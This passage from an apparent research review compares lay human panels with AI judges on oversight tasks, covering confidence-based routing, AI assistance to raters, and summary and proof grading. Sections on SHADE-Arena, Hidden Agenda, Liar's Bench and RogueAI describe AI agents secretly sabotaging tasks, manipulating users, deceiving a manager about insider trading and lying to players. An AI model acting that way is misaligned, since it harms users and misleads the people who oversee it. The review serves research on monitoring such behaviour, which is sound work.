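| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | 29.7% | 61.6% | −32 | 6.9% |
| SHADE-Arena | 42.2% | 57.8% | −16 | 21.9% |
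| Humanity's Last Exam | 12.5% | 19.3% | −7 | 5.7% |
| All except SimpleQA (952 items) | 49.9% | 68.9% | −19 | 8.9% |

As difficulty rises, the human advantage in these results follows a path closer to a U than an inverted U. We would expect a U when the AI is more able at every level of difficulty. If we take the AI's accuracy as a rough guide to difficulty, people trailed by 17 points on the two easiest sets, by 24 on GPQA, by 32 on the reasoning puzzles, and by only 7 on Humanity's Last Exam. But the sets differ in much more than difficulty, and the three deception sets fit the pattern poorly.

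The gap is small on Humanity's Last Exam because both the human panels and the AI got most of the questions wrong. The panels answered 11 of the 88 correctly and the AI answered 17, and both were wrong on 66. People did better than the AI only on Hidden Agenda, where they got 50 of the 60 conversations right and the AI got 49.

### How much people could have corrected

Human panels were right on 85 of the 296 items that GPT-5-mini got wrong, which is 8.9% of all 952 items. The correction risk was three times as large, at 27.9%. A perfect router would have raised accuracy from 68.9% to 77.8%.

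If human and AI errors had been independent, the opportunity would have been 15.5%. Mixing easy and hard sets explains about half of the shortfall, since the opportunity would have been only 12.0% even if errors had been independent within each set. The remaining three points are lost because people and the AI tended to fail on the same questions within a set. Raters who consulted AI tools may have added to that overlap.

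SHADE-Arena has by far the largest opportunity, but guessing could have produced it. The AI was wrong on 27 of the 64 transcripts, and human panels were right on 14 of those. Since the question is yes-or-no, guessing would be expected to get 13 or 14 right. On the 37 transcripts that the AI judged correctly, the panels were right on only 13, fewer than the 18 or 19 expected from guessing.

The reference labels may partly explain these low scores. Xu and colleagues counted a SHADE-Arena transcript as deceptive if the agent completed its secret task, and as innocent if it completed only the ordinary one. An agent that tried to sabotage something and failed would therefore count as innocent, and a judge who noticed the attempt would be marked wrong. In their later study, Shi and colleagues found a transcript in which an AI had correctly described data being smuggled out, although the transcript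 was labeled as showing nothing wrong.

### Why low confidence pointed to the wrong items

Xu and colleagues tried several rules for sending items to people according to the AI's confidence. The best rule reached 69.3% accuracy, 0.4 percentage points more than the AI alone, or four more items out of 952. It sent people 9 of the 85 items that they got right and the AI got wrong.

GPT-5-mini's average confidence, after the researchers had adjusted it to match its accuracy, explains most of this failure:

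| Who was right | Average AI confidence |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.81 |
| Only the AI | 0.77 |
| Only people | 0.65 |
| Neither | 0.52 |

A router that starts with the least confident items mostly selects questions that nobody can answer. The questions worth routing have higher confidence and are mixed in with many that the AI got right. Even a threshold chosen in hindsight from the test data would have reached only 69.5%.

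On the 122 test items with the lowest confidence, single raters were right 28.4% of the time, human panels 35.2% and the AI 37.7%. The published totals imply that only the panel was right on 19 of these items, only the AI on 22, and neither on 57. Choosing uncertain items cut the panels' deficit from 19 points to between 2 and 3, but didn't put them ahead of the AI, as doing so had in fact-checking.

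The two studies got different results partly because they identified uncertain items differently. Jain and colleagues counted how often repeated runs of their AI agreed, and compared only sentences from chatbot answers. Xu and colleagues used the model's stated confidence and compared items from eight very different sets, so low confidence partly meant that an item came from a set that was hard for everyone.

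When an AI is unsure about a fact, lay raters can also search the web for a better source. Searching helps them much less with a logic puzzle, a long story or a problem in organic chemistry. On the 20 low-confidence questions from FACTS Search, human panels were right on 9 and the AI on 6, while on the 16 from QuALITY, the panels were right on 6 and the AI on 10. These samples are tiny, and single raters barely beat the AI on the FACTS questions, but the results are consistent with the fact-checking study.

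As *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) sets out, a system should defer to the human when the human is more likely to be right than the model. Suppose an AI is 40% sure of its answer to a question from Humanity's Last Exam. It should keep the question, because a lay panel is right on only about one in eight. If the AI is 80% sure about a Hidden Agenda conversation, it should hand the conversation over, because panels there are right 83% of the time. A rule based only on whether the AI's confidence exceeds a threshold between 40% and 80% would make the wrong choice in both cases.

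### Confidence on deception tasks

GPT-5-mini's confidence did not separate its right answers from its wrong ones on deception tasks. AUROC, a common measure of this, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Xu and colleagues tested 39 ways of measuring or adjusting confidence. The best reached 0.81 on a sample from all eight sets, but all 39 scored about 0.5 on 306 deception items.

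Adjusting the confidence scores can't solve this problem. A judge that is right on 70% of items and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't be used to choose which items to route. Even the 0.81 somewhat overstates how useful confidence is for routing items within a single set, because a model's pooled score goes up if it is less confident on hard sets than on easy ones.

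Asking the model the same question several times has a similar weakness, because a model can make the same mistake every time. Shi and colleagues tested this with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, which gave five identical answers to 62% of the items on SHADE-Arena. Agreement among the answers predicted whether they were right with an AUROC of only 0.56. A separate confidence estimator, trained on the model's reasoning and answers, reached 0.67. When the researchers used the reference labels to check four of the answers and predicted whether the fifth was right, they reached 0.90. Most of the model's errors therefore recurred on the same items, which makes them predictable in principle, but neither practical method came close to that score.

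### Safety tasks that are hard for AI

Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgments from 416 lay raters in July and August 2026, using eight datasets related to AI safety. They compared the raters with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. People scored 62.5% overall, close behind Sonnet's 65.3%. The table gives results for the items kept for testing, where overall scores were slightly higher.

| Dataset | What the judge decides | People | Sonnet | Human lead (points) |
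|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAgentBench | Whether a household robot should carry out a task | 84.7% | 78.3% | +6 |
| Liar's Bench | Whether an AI's final message is deceptive | 46.9% | 46.6% | 0 |
| FACTS Search | The answer to a factual question | 80.4% | 81.2% | −1 |
| CulturalBench | Which statements about a culture are true | 71.0% | 72.8% | −2 |
| Attune | Which of two replies a user preferred | 46.1% | 53.4% | −7 |
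| SHADE-Arena | Whether an agent's behaviour is suspicious | about 61% | 68.9% | −8 |
| BBEH-Safety | The answer to a reasoning question | 39.9% | 49.2% | −9 |
| Difference awareness | When groups should be treated differently | 37.9% | 84.5% | −47 |

There is no inverted U here either. People roughly matched Sonnet on Liar's Bench, which was hard for both, and on FACTS Search, which was fairly easy for both. On Liar's Bench, both did worse than a coin toss would on a yes-or-no question, so much of the apparent opportunity there may be luck. The last row covers only 58 items.

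Across all items, human panels corrected 37% of Sonnet's errors, compared with 29% of GPT-5-mini's in the earlier study. But in both studies the correction opportunity was a little under 60% of what it would have been if errors were independent (12.7% versus 21.7%, and 8.9% versus 15.5%).

The 19-point and 3-point gaps don't show that people are much closer to AI on safety tasks than on exam questions, because the researchers chose datasets for the two studies in ways that pushed the gap in opposite directions. Xu and colleagues looked for tasks on which AI clearly beat lay people. Shi and colleagues required a test model to score below 70%, which makes people look better by comparison. They rejected a task about finding hidden backdoors in code because the model had already reached 95.8%. Neither gap is a fair estimate for oversight work in general.

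### What people caught

In Hidden Agenda, people and GPT-5-mini noticed different threats. The cases that only people judged correctly usually involved social manipulation of the user, such as the assistant steering a conversation toward a researcher's email address, while those that only the AI judged correctly involved technical dangers, such as a malicious link presented as a learning resource. In SHADE-Arena, people noticed actions resembling everyday fraud, such as manipulating social media, while the AI was better at noticing when an agent had allocated the wrong amount of money.

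This division of labour makes sense, since most adults know what it is like to be pressured or conned, and few enjoy checking every line of a budget. But the evidence for it comes from only 13 conversations in the Hidden Agenda test items. Only people were right on seven of them, and only the AI was right on the other six.

On Liar's Bench, people mostly helped by recognising honesty. One part of the dataset concerns an AI trading agent that receives insider tips and then reports to its manager. Human panels correctly judged 31 honest reports that Sonnet called deceptive, and the reverse happened only twice. Sonnet caught four deceptive reports that the panels missed, and the panels caught none that Sonnet missed. Human judgment would therefore help a reviewer avoid many false alarms here, but not catch any more deception.

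The pattern was different for household robots. On tasks that spelled out the objects and actions, people refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only 2 that people accepted. But people also wrongly refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted. The human advantage on unsafe tasks was much smaller against Gemini: people refused 20 that Gemini accepted, and Gemini refused 8 that people accepted. The benefit of human judges therefore depends on which model they are checking, and a developer would have to measure it again after changing models.

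On CulturalBench, the number of statements Sonnet marks as true can help identify which questions to send to people, without relying on its confidence. Each question has several statements to judge, and in 93% of questions exactly one is true. When Sonnet marked more than one as true and people disagreed with it, people were right 96 times and Sonnet 23 times. When it marked exactly one, Sonnet was right in 133 disagreements and people in 20. Sending people only the questions where Sonnet marked more than one statement as true would have corrected 73 more answers than it spoiled, about 6% of the dataset. However, this rule comes from looking at the results, and a developer who knew that usually only one statement was true could tell the model so instead.

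Other evidence gives little reason to think that untrained people are good at detecting AI deception. In *RogueAI* (2026), members of the public in Italy questioned two AI agents, one of which had instructions to deceive them. They picked out the deceiver in 56.6% of 415 sessions, where guessing would give 50%. The deceptive agent tended to give shorter, more hedged and less helpful answers, but the players didn't use these cues.

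### Routing on the safety tasks

Shi and colleagues tested confidence routing in 260 combinations of dataset, model, type of human help and confidence measure. For each combination, they used the routing rule that did best on the test items. Even with this advantage, routing was on average 0.3 points less accurate than the better of the two judges alone.

Despite that average, there were some modest successes. Over all 3,163 test items, the best rule for combining Sonnet with unassisted people scored 68.0%, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone. On FACTS Search, it raised accuracy from 81.2% to 86.2%. Routing had also helped most on FACTS Search in the earlier study, by 1.6 points. Confidence routing seems to work best for facts that a person can look up, the kind of task where it first succeeded.

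The rules often failed because they sent almost no items to people. One rule combined human and AI confidence to estimate each judge's chance of being right. With Gemini, it always chose the AI, so it missed all 418 available human corrections. Another rule used a threshold on Gemini's confidence and sent people only 54 items.

Unanimous AI answers were a particular problem on the unsafe robot tasks, where Sonnet often gave the same wrong verdict all five times. When the human panel unanimously disagreed, the rule broke the tie in favour of the AI and so missed 39 corrections. Results also varied by dataset when Sonnet's answers were split, with no more than three of the five agreeing. In those cases, people won the disagreements on CulturalBench by 33 to 17, but lost them on BBEH-Safety by 11 to 17.

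Shi and colleagues tested a router that looked at the question instead of the AI's confidence. They turned the patterns from the earlier study into written instructions, such as sending people simple factual look-ups and cases of social manipulation. A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, then read each question and chose a judge. Averaged over the eight datasets, this router scored 1.1 points worse than always using the AI, a difference that was not statistically significant. It scored 4.6 points better on Liar's Bench and 6.9 points worse on CulturalBench.

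The written rules were also hard to apply consistently. One rule assigned slow, mechanical procedures to people and formal reasoning to the AI. When the researchers added worked examples to the instructions, the router switched judges on 20 of 54 logic puzzles. It described the same puzzles as mechanical when it assigned them to people and as formal reasoning when it assigned them to the AI.

Confidence-based and question-based routing also missed many of the same corrections. On the datasets that matter most for safety (robot, lying and sabotage), they jointly missed about 59% of the items where a human verdict would have helped, compared with 3–4% on the other five datasets.

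### What happened when raters saw AI answers

Both studies tested two kinds of AI assistance meant to make raters more accurate. In top-N assistance, the AI shows the rater its N most likely answers with a short reason for each. In subtask delegation, the AI breaks the question into smaller ones, answers those it is confident about and leaves the rest to the rater. The AI then combines all the answers into a final one.

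Xu and colleagues gave raters two suggested answers on the low-confidence items. Individual raters' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from items the AI had got right, where raters improved by 17 points. On items it had got wrong, they improved by only 5 points, which could be chance.

The assistance also made raters' judgments more alike. Without it, a majority vote of three raters was about 7 points more accurate than a single rater (35.2% compared with 28.4%). Voting added almost nothing when raters had assistance (38.5% compared with 38.3%), probably because people who had seen the same suggestions made the same mistakes. The assistance therefore raised the accuracy of a three-person panel by only about 3 points, compared with 10 points for single raters.

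Shi and colleagues tried to keep raters from just accepting the AI's top answer by showing three suggestions in random order and hiding the AI's confidence. Raters still followed the AI when it was wrong. The table shows panel accuracy in percent and compares each form of assistance with the model that provided it. Figures marked "about" were calculated from the published ones.

| Condition | All items | AI right | AI wrong | Opportunity | Risk | Perfect router |
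|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, compared with Sonnet | 62.5 | about 76 | 36.7 | 12.7 | 15.5 | 78.0 |
| Three suggestions from Sonnet | 61.7 | about 84 | 20.6 | about 7 | about 11 | about 72 |
| Alone, compared with Gemini | 62.5 | about 78 | 36.2 | 13.2 | 14.2 | 76.6 |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 64.5 | about 89 | 21.8 | about 8 | about 7 | about 71 |

Subtask delegation made people 2 points more accurate overall, but it lowered the best result any router could achieve by about 5 points, because the raters' verdicts had become more like Gemini's. The assistance would slightly help a developer who planned to use the human verdict by itself, but it would hurt one who wanted people to catch Gemini's errors.

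One item from Liar's Bench shows how this can happen. A trading agent bought shares after several insider tips and told its manager that it had taken the tips into account. The reference label was "not deceptive", because the agent had disclosed the tips, and all three unassisted raters agreed. The AI offered the assisted raters both answers, and its argument for "deceptive" was that the message was meant to hide the real reason for the trade. All three assisted raters chose "deceptive", but they were less confident than the unassisted raters.

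Offering a correct alternative rarely helped. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, raters who chose from the list picked the correct suggestion 11% of the time on Liar's Bench and 16% on Attune. On unsafe robot tasks with detailed plans, panel accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with suggestions and to 84.9% with subtasks.

Subtask delegation depends on asking the right smaller questions. In the earlier study, GPT-5-mini split a Hidden Agenda conversation about gardening into ten questions on topics such as weeds and ground cover, but none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. With delegation, panels got all 17 low-confidence deception items wrong. They also got only 1 of 12 GPQA questions right, compared with 6 without help. But delegation helped with factual questions that consist of separate look-ups, raising accuracy on 20 FACTS items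 from 45% to 55%.

Shi and colleagues corrected the worst of this by having the AI state the overall goal and explain how each subtask served it. Assisted panels then scored 71.7% on SHADE-Arena, compared with about 61% for unassisted ones. But Gemini alone also scored 71.7%, so it isn't clear that people added anything. On CulturalBench, the AI had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so the raters mostly reviewed its work.

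Assistance may not have caused the whole change in these comparisons. The researchers ran each condition as a separate study, and it is unclear from their records whether they assigned people to conditions at random. They also used a different model for each form of assistance, so the method's effect cannot be separated from the model's. On FACTS Search, the assisting models had no web access, unlike the models in the accuracy comparison. Accuracy with three suggestions fell by 26 points there, which must account for some of the overall decline on items the AI got wrong.

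People can also trust an accurate AI too little. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants tried to detect deception with help from an accurate AI model. The model alone had an AUROC of 0.90, but people who saw its predictions reached only 0.76, partly because they dismissed confident accusations that were correct. With a poor model, people scored 0.57, about the same as the model itself. Systems that show people AI verdicts therefore need to discourage both too much trust and too little, and the right balance may depend on whether the AI is accusing someone or clearing them.

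### Small samples, lay raters and newer models

Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting a true routing gain of 0.4 points. A test with the usual 5% false alarm rate would show a gain almost as often if there were none. The study therefore doesn't show whether routing helped slightly or not at all, but it does rule out these particular rules having captured much of the possible 8.9-point gain.

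Some of the study's statistical claims also look too strong. In a model fitted to single raters' answers on the low-confidence items, the odds of a correct answer were 2.6 times as high with routing as with the AI alone. But the raw accuracies were 39% with routing and 38% with the AI alone, so the odds differed by a factor of only about 1.1. The effect was not significant in the analysis of majority votes.

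Human panels scored 42% on SHADE-Arena in the first study and about 61% in the second, although both studies drew on sets of 106 transcripts from the benchmark. The second study used a new rating platform, and the first reported results for only 64 of its transcripts. This gap suggests that lay accuracy depends on instructions, recruitment and luck as well as on the difficulty of the task.

All the raters were lay people, which matters most for GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. Experts would surely correct more errors in their own fields. They might also be better at recognising when the AI is wrong, the skill the assisted raters lacked. Neither study shows how large the improvement would be.

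The AI models have also improved since then. Claude Fable 5 scores 55.5% on Humanity's Last Exam in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, nearly three times GPT-5-mini's 19.3%. In Xu and colleagues' study, lay panels corrected only 5 of GPT-5-mini's 71 errors on that exam. If panels corrected the same share of Claude Fable 5's errors, the opportunity would fall from 5.7% to about 3%. On GPQA, where the best models now score about 95%, the same calculation gives less than 2%.

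AI judges may be slower to improve at detecting deception. Sonnet 4.6 is a stronger model than GPT-5-mini, but it still misjudged 31% of the SHADE-Arena transcripts and more than half of the Liar's Bench items. Some of those errors are probably due to wrong reference answers, so a developer should have specialists check the answers before paying for more human verdicts on these tasks.

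## Summaries and exam answers: items hard for people and items hard for models

The item response calculations used one difficulty for each item, shared by people and AI judges. Studies of summary rating and short-answer grading have measured the two difficulties separately and found that they barely match. In other tasks, such as comparing translations, AI judges agree less with people on items that people disagree about. Some of that drop would occur even if AI judges found those items no harder, because the reference labels for those items are less reliable.

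### Rating news summaries

In October 2026, Cong and colleagues compared difficulty for people with difficulty for AI models on SummEval, the 1,600 news summaries that Narayanan also studied. The experts and lay raters had scored each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities: consistency (whether the article supports the summary's claims), coherence (whether the sentences form an organised whole), fluency and relevance. Cong and colleagues had 17 open models score the same summaries.

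A low score doesn't mean that a summary is hard to judge, since every rater may see at once that it is bad. Raters can also differ just because some are stricter. To remove these effects, the researchers fitted an extension of the item response formula, once for people and once for AI models:

$$\log\frac{P(c+1)}{P(c)} = \theta - \rho - \delta - \tau_c$$

Here $P(c)$ is the chance that a rater gives score $c$, $\theta$ is the summary's overall quality, $\rho$ is the rater's severity, $\delta$ is how severely raters in general score the particular quality being scored, and $\tau_c$ is how hard it is to get from score $c$ to the next. The formula predicts a score for each rater, and the average distance between predicted and actual scores is the item's residual hardness. If it predicts 4.2, 3.8 and 3.5 for three raters who give 5, 2 and 4, the distances are 0.8, 1.8 and 0.5, so the residual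 hardness is about 1.0.

Each of the 6,400 items is one summary scored on one quality. Cong and colleagues called an item hard for a group of judges if its residual hardness was above that group's median.

| Quality | Hard for people | Hard for AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 50.8% | 74.7% |
| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% |
| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% |

Across all items, residual hardness for people and for AI judges had a correlation of only 0.09, although the two groups' estimates of the summaries' quality correlated at 0.37. With only the experts and the seven largest models included, the correlation for quality rose to 0.69, but the one for hardness stayed at 0.09. Items that were easy for people and hard for AI made up 23.3% of the total, compared with the 25% expected if the two kinds of hardness were unrelated.

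Cong and colleagues suggest that consistency is hard for AI judges because they have to check facts against the article, while people differ over coherence because they apply different standards. Of the summaries made of copied sentences, 39% were hard for people to rate, compared with 54% of rewritten ones. For AI judges, the two types were about equally hard (52% and 49%).

However, residual hardness measures how far scores stray from a prediction, not how often they are wrong. The formula gives each summary a single overall quality, so if a well-written summary contains an invented fact, every judge may correctly give it a 1 for consistency and the item will still look hard. In Narayanan's results, Qwen models with at least 7 billion parameters matched the experts better on consistency (correlations of 0.61 to 0.64) than on coherence (0.37 to 0.57). These results don't suggest that AI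 judges are especially inaccurate on consistency, although the experts' consistency scores were more reliable, which makes them easier to match.

The human ratings also have problems. The experts' Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71 after they saw one another's first-round scores, so some items may look easy for experts because they had moved toward each other. The hardness scores are also noisy, with at most eight human raters per item, and this noise pulls their correlation with anything else toward zero. Difficulty for people and difficulty for models are probably more strongly correlated than the measured 0.09, but noise alone does not easily explain the large and opposite gaps on consistency and coherence.

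### Grading short answers

Questions that human graders find easy to mark can be hard for AI models. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) combined 890 results from eight studies in which language models graded school students' answers to the same ten questions. Each result was a quadratic weighted kappa, a version of kappa for ordered scores that counts a two-point disagreement four times as heavily as a one-point one.

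How well human graders agreed with each other on a question did not predict how well the models agreed with them. The estimated effect was zero, with a 95% interval from −0.27 to 0.28. Ten questions are too few to rule out a moderate relation in either direction, however many models grade them. Hardy still found no clear relation after excluding two studies, one that supplied 360 of the 890 results and another with questionable data.

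The most striking mismatch is on a reading question that asks for one character trait of a girl named Rose, with a detail from the story to support it. Human graders had a kappa of 0.97, the highest of the ten questions. The best specialised model reached 0.73 and GPT-4 only 0.50. Students sometimes gave a passing emotion or an action, such as "frustrated" or "helping", and models often mistook these for character traits. More detailed instructions made little difference in Hardy's informal trials. The newest models in the analysis are from the GPT-4 generation, so current models may well do better.

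AI graders agree with one another about which answers are hard. In their May 2026 study of 17 AI graders, Cong and colleagues estimated each answer's difficulty separately from two random halves of the models, and the two estimates correlated at about 0.79. Hard answers tended to share few words with the reference answer and to differ from other students' answers, while length hardly mattered. These correlations were weak, at most about 0.3.

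On the hardest fifth of answers in one of the two datasets, Gemma 3 12B, the model that held up best, was right only 17% of the time, below the 20% expected from picking one of the five labels at random. Some of that drop comes from the method, since the answers were ranked by the models' own errors. But the models also made the same kind of mistake, which a majority vote would not fix. As answers got harder, they increasingly chose "partially correct" regardless of the correct label, and they often marked partially correct answers as fully correct.

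A question's difficulty also differs from the difficulty of grading its answers. In *Knockout LLM Assessment*, Sandan, Dinh and Niehues (2025) had three Llama models grade answers to university exam questions labelled easy, medium or hard. When the models graded one answer at a time, their scores correlated more strongly with the experts' on hard questions than on easy ones. Sandan and colleagues suggest that the models lacked course-specific knowledge. Most answers to easy questions may also have earned similar marks, which would tend to lower the correlation. The models did much better on easy questions when they compared answers in a knockout tournament.

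### Translations that divide human raters

On translations, the items that divide people do seem harder for AI judges. In *FiRE* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), three raters compared pairs of Chinese translations of English and Russian sentences. For each pair, they said which translation was more faithful, which was more fluent and which better matched the original's style, or called a tie. *FiRE* used the majority verdict as the reference label, called a pair easy if all three raters agreed and hard if only two did, and dropped pairs on which all three differed.

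The table shows how often, on average, seven AI judges, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, agreed with the majority on pairs of translations from English. It covers only pairs where the majority preferred one translation.

| Criterion | All three raters agreed | Two of three agreed | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 57.6% | 43.4% | 14.2 |
| Fluency | 68.2% | 56.6% | 11.6 |
| Style | 63.8% | 57.3% | 6.5 |

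An AI judge would agree with the majority less often on the hard pairs, where raters split, even if every pair were equally difficult. Suppose there are two options and three raters, each right on 80% of pairs, with independent errors. When all three agree, they are right 98% of the time. When they split two to one, the majority is right only 80% of the time. An AI judge that is right on 70% of each kind of pair will agree with the majority on 69% of the unanimous pairs and 62% of the split ones.

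A fall of that size would account for all of the drop on style and about half of the drop on faithfulness. The rest of the faithfulness drop may be real difficulty, or the raters' majority verdicts may be less reliable than in this example. If the split pairs had simply confused the AI judges, we would expect their verdicts to change more often on those pairs than on unanimous ones when the translations swapped places, but that did not happen consistently. On faithfulness, QwQ-32B kept its verdict after the swap on 60% of the unanimous pairs and 78% of the split ones.

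Other studies have found that people and AI judges tend to have difficulty with the same items. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many cultures, human graders disagreed on 27% of the answers on which two AI judges disagreed, 8.4 times the rate for other answers. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people rated each response. AI judges making a two-way choice matched the winning label 80% of the time when three or four people had chosen it, and 75.5% when only two had.

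Some of this shared disagreement comes from unclear instructions rather than from a weakness of either kind of judge. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), three doctoral students, repeated text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies, using 13 AI models, 165 crowdworkers and themselves as judges. The models disagreed more, with people and with one another, on the texts that divided the students. When the researchers clarified a vague set of coding rules, agreement rose both among people and between people and capable models.

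*Beyond correlation* (2024) points out that an overall figure for agreement between people and AI can hide these differences. It proposes reporting results separately for items on which human raters agree and items on which they don't.

### Ambiguity, missing knowledge and tedious checking

The results differ partly because "hard" can mean that an item is ambiguous, that the judge lacks knowledge, or that checking it takes a lot of work. A summary of a company's annual report could be hard in all three ways.

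Two careful readers may disagree about whether the summary gives too much space to the chairman's plans. The instructions allow more than one answer, and only clearer instructions could make a single answer correct. This ambiguity lowers agreement for people and AI judges alike.

The summary may also claim that a change in accounting rules raised profits. An accountant can judge this claim, but most lay raters can't, and an AI judge may or may not have learned the rule. Missing knowledge can therefore put either people or models at a disadvantage. It held back lay people on GPQA, and on the question about Rose the models seem to have lacked a distinction that human graders shared.

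Finally, the summary may contain 40 figures that have to match the report's tables. Anyone can check them, but it takes time and people's attention slips. In SummEval, the longest article had only 540 words, so people could check a summary with little effort, while small AI models may still have missed details. On long documents, AI models could easily be the better judges, as they were with the misallocated money in SHADE-Arena.

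Gao and colleagues sorted items by how much human raters disagreed. Sorting this way tends to pick out ambiguous items, so AI agreement falls along with human agreement. It misses items that people easily agree on but AI models lack the knowledge to judge, and items where every human rater overlooks the same wrong figure.

### Whose difficulty is on the axis

If the items that are hard for people are unrelated to those that are hard for models, the same verdicts can show the human lead rising or falling with difficulty, depending on whose difficulty is used to sort the items. Suppose each judge is right on 90% of the items it finds easy and 30% of those it finds hard, with independent errors within each group. Each row of this table covers a quarter of the items.

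| Items | Human accuracy | AI accuracy | Human lead (points) | Correction opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for both | 90% | 90% | 0 | 9% |
| Easy for people, hard for AI | 90% | 30% | +60 | 63% |
| Hard for people, easy for AI | 30% | 90% | −60 | 3% |
| Hard for both | 30% | 30% | 0 | 21% |

The human lead on these items rises from −30 to +30 points as they get harder for AI, and falls from +30 to −30 as they get harder for people. Sorting the items by how many of the two judges find them hard gives an average lead of zero at every level, but the correction opportunity rises from 9% to 33%, then falls to 21%. Only this last way of sorting produces an inverted U, and only in the correction opportunity.

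When Jain and colleagues sorted sentences by AI confidence, people did better than the AI at fact-checking the ones it was unsure about. Sorting the same sentences by disagreement among the human raters might well have shown people's lead shrinking. A fair test of the inverted U therefore also needs separate measures of difficulty for people and for AI.

The items worth sending to people are those that are easy for people and hard for AI. Cong and colleagues tried to predict which summary ratings were of this kind from features such as wording, length and the number of digits. Their predictor had an AUROC of only 0.63 and did worse on articles it had not seen. At a typical cut-off, only about a third of the items it flagged were of this kind, compared with 23% of all items, so a developer who relied on it would mostly send people the wrong items.

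## Mathematical proofs: expert graders, AI graders and formal checking

Judging a proof depends less on taste than judging a summary does, because each step either follows from the earlier ones or doesn't. Proofs also range in difficulty from school contests to unsolved research problems, and a computer program can check some of them mechanically. The best AI judges tell correct contest proofs from incorrect ones about as well as experts do, but experts are probably still better at giving partial credit. AI judges miss many errors in research-level proofs, and studies so far have not compared them fairly with people.

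### Contest proofs, correct or incorrect

Proofs need to be graded separately from final answers because a correct answer can come from an invalid argument. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by 8% and OpenAI o3's by almost 30% when a valid proof was required as well as a correct final answer.

The corpus contains 5,062 proofs that six AI models wrote for 1,010 problems, mostly from high-school contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Thirteen judges, who had all competed at the IMO or reached the last stage of selection for it, marked the proofs correct or incorrect. They had the official solution where one existed and, after the first few hundred proofs, an AI summary that pointed out possible gaps without giving a verdict. Judges could abstain if they lacked the expertise or found a proof too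 convoluted, so the corpus may contain fewer of the proofs that are hardest to check. They marked their verdict as uncertain for less than 3% of the proofs.

Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error. If each judge errs independently with probability $p$, two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong:

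$$(1-p)^2 + p^2 = 0.904$$

This gives $p \approx 0.05$, so a single expert would be right about 95% of the time. The true error rate is higher if experts tend to overlook the same errors.

GPT-5, the best AI judge, matched the expert label on 89.3% of 292 test proofs in a single pass, and on 90.8% by majority vote over five passes. Dekoninck and colleagues compare these figures with the 90.4% agreement between two experts and conclude that AI judges have reached human level. The comparison is reasonable because all three figures measure agreement with an expert's label rather than accuracy, although the 90.4% comes from a different sample of the corpus. If 5% of the labels are wrong, and again assuming independent errors, GPT-5 was right on about 94% of proofs in one pass and 95% with five.

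At that level, people and AI make few errors for each other to correct. If their errors were independent, an expert would correct GPT-5's single-pass verdict on about 6% of proofs and change a correct verdict to a wrong one on about 5%. GPT-5's score alone is uncertain by 3.5 points either way, so we can't tell from the study which judge is better.

Other AI judges did much worse. GPT-4.1 matched 61.4% of the labels, less than the 64% it would have matched by rejecting every proof. Three of four models were least accurate on proofs they had written. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, judged 91.6% of o3's proofs correctly but only 79.4% of its own.

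Grading accuracy also fell on 560 proofs from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, to 83.6% for GPT-5 and from 85.4% to 70.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Putnam problems were not harder for the models to solve, since Gemini 2.5 Pro solved about 83% of a set of them, while the best model solved only 18% of the IMO shortlist problems in the main part of the corpus. One possible reason for the drop is that more of the Putnam proofs were correct, which would lower the accuracy of a judge that rejects proofs too readily. The 90.4% agreement between experts covers both levels together, so it doesn't show whether people also found the Putnam proofs harder to judge.

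Giving the AI judges official solutions hardly helped, changing their accuracy by between −2.7 and +4.7 points. A correct reference had restored most of the accuracy that judges lost on single-answer exam questions they couldn't solve, but a judge grading a proof still has to check every step.

### Partial credit

Olympiad graders give each solution a mark from 0 to 7, and a grader who is one point off has done better than one who is five points off. Quadratic weighted kappa, the measure in Hardy's analysis of short answers, takes this into account:

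$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{D}{D_{\text{chance}}}, \qquad D = \sum_{i=0}^{7}\sum_{j=0}^{7} (i-j)^2\,p_{ij}$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the share of solutions that receive mark $i$ from one grader and $j$ from the other, so $D$ is the average squared gap between their marks. $D_{\text{chance}}$ is the average squared gap expected after randomly shuffling one grader's marks among the solutions. A value of 1 means identical marks, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

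Suppose two graders give the same mark to half the solutions and differ by one point on the rest, so the average squared gap is 0.5. If the solutions vary widely in quality and shuffling the marks among them would raise that average to 8, kappa is 0.94. If nearly all the solutions deserve similar marks and shuffling would raise the average only to 1, kappa is 0.50, even though the graders are just as close. *RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) warns of this effect, which makes kappas from different sets of proofs hard to compare.

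*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) used the measure to compare experts and AI graders on the same 48 solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). The researchers made each solution by drawing a target mark at random, then adding errors by hand to a correct reference solution, such as an unjustified use of a lemma, until it should earn that mark.

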